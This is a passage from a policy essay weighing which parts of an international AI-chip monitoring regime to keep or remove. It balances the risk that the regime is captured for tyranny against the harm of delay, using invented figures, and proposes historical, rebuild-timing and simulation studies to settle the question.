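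Some parts of the monitoring would be much harder to rebuild than others. Technicians could reinstall stored network taps within weeks, and interviews could restart almost immediately. But if nobody had tracked the output of chip factories for five years, inspectors would have to search for several generations of unregistered chips.

Governments could therefore remove some parts and keep others. Imagine that factory tracking accounts for 0.1 points of the yearly capture risk and prevents 6 of the 10 points of harm from delay. Everything else accounts for the other 0.4 points of risk and prevents the remaining 4 points of harm:

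| Part | Yearly benefit | Yearly risk of capture | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory tracking | 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 points | 0.1 points | Keep |
| Everything else | 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 points | 0.4 points | Remove |

With these invented figures, keeping the whole system would be no better or worse than removing it, while keeping only the factory tracking would be 0.2 points better than either each year. The same method applies to any regime whose parts governments can separate. Files on researchers look like a strong candidate for early removal, because officials could easily misuse them and could interview people again if necessary.

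Remote off switches are the hardest case because governments that gave them up would need years to get them back, since engineers would have to put them into a new generation of chips. But the switches would also be the part of the system most useful to somebody who wanted to dominate others. Buterin's single set of signatures for all devices would reduce that danger, because using the switch against a rival would also stop the user's own chips. The signers would still have great power over everyone who depended on AI.

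### What would settle the dispute

Historians could estimate how often capture happens by studying inspection and licensing agencies that had power over an important industry. They would count the cases in which rulers used an agency to entrench themselves and nobody reversed it within ten years. Across 50 agencies studied over 40 years each, they should find about 10 cases if the yearly rate per agency is 0.5%, and about 2 if it is 0.1%. Even a smaller study would help, because finding no cases in 600 agency-years would make a rate above 0.5% unlikely. The results would be better than a guess, though they would apply only loosely to an agency that could switch off computers around the world.

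Governments could test how long it would take to rebuild the monitoring. Two countries could monitor a few data centers, then remove the monitoring and stop exchanging records for a year. They would then order a surprise restart and time how long it took to account for every chip. If inspectors found them all within two months, the brake-pedal argument would justify keeping very little. If a tenth of the chips were still missing after a year, there would be a strong case for continuing to track new ones.

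A simulation could test the safeguards. One team would play the Executive Council, with secret instructions to hold back a rival's AI industry while appearing to follow the treaty. Other teams would see only what the treaty required the Council to publish. If they regularly missed the abuse, or noticed it but could not stop it, negotiators would need to redesign the Council before giving it control of any chips.

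None of this would show how much a pause reduces the risk of catastrophe, which people will have to keep estimating from arguments and partial evidence. Nor would it show how bad permanent tyranny is compared with extinction. Sunstein distinguishes irreversible harm that reduces people's flexibility from harm that destroys something unlike anything else, and people may reasonably refuse to measure both on one scale. For those who do compare them, the answer greatly affects how long the monitoring is acceptable. Someone who thinks tyranny is twice as bad as extinction would halve the allowed capture risk in the first example, and the balance point would fall from 21 years to about 10. Someone who thinks extinction is ten times worse than tyranny would accept the monitoring for any length of time, because even certain capture would at most cancel out the 10 points that the pause had gained.
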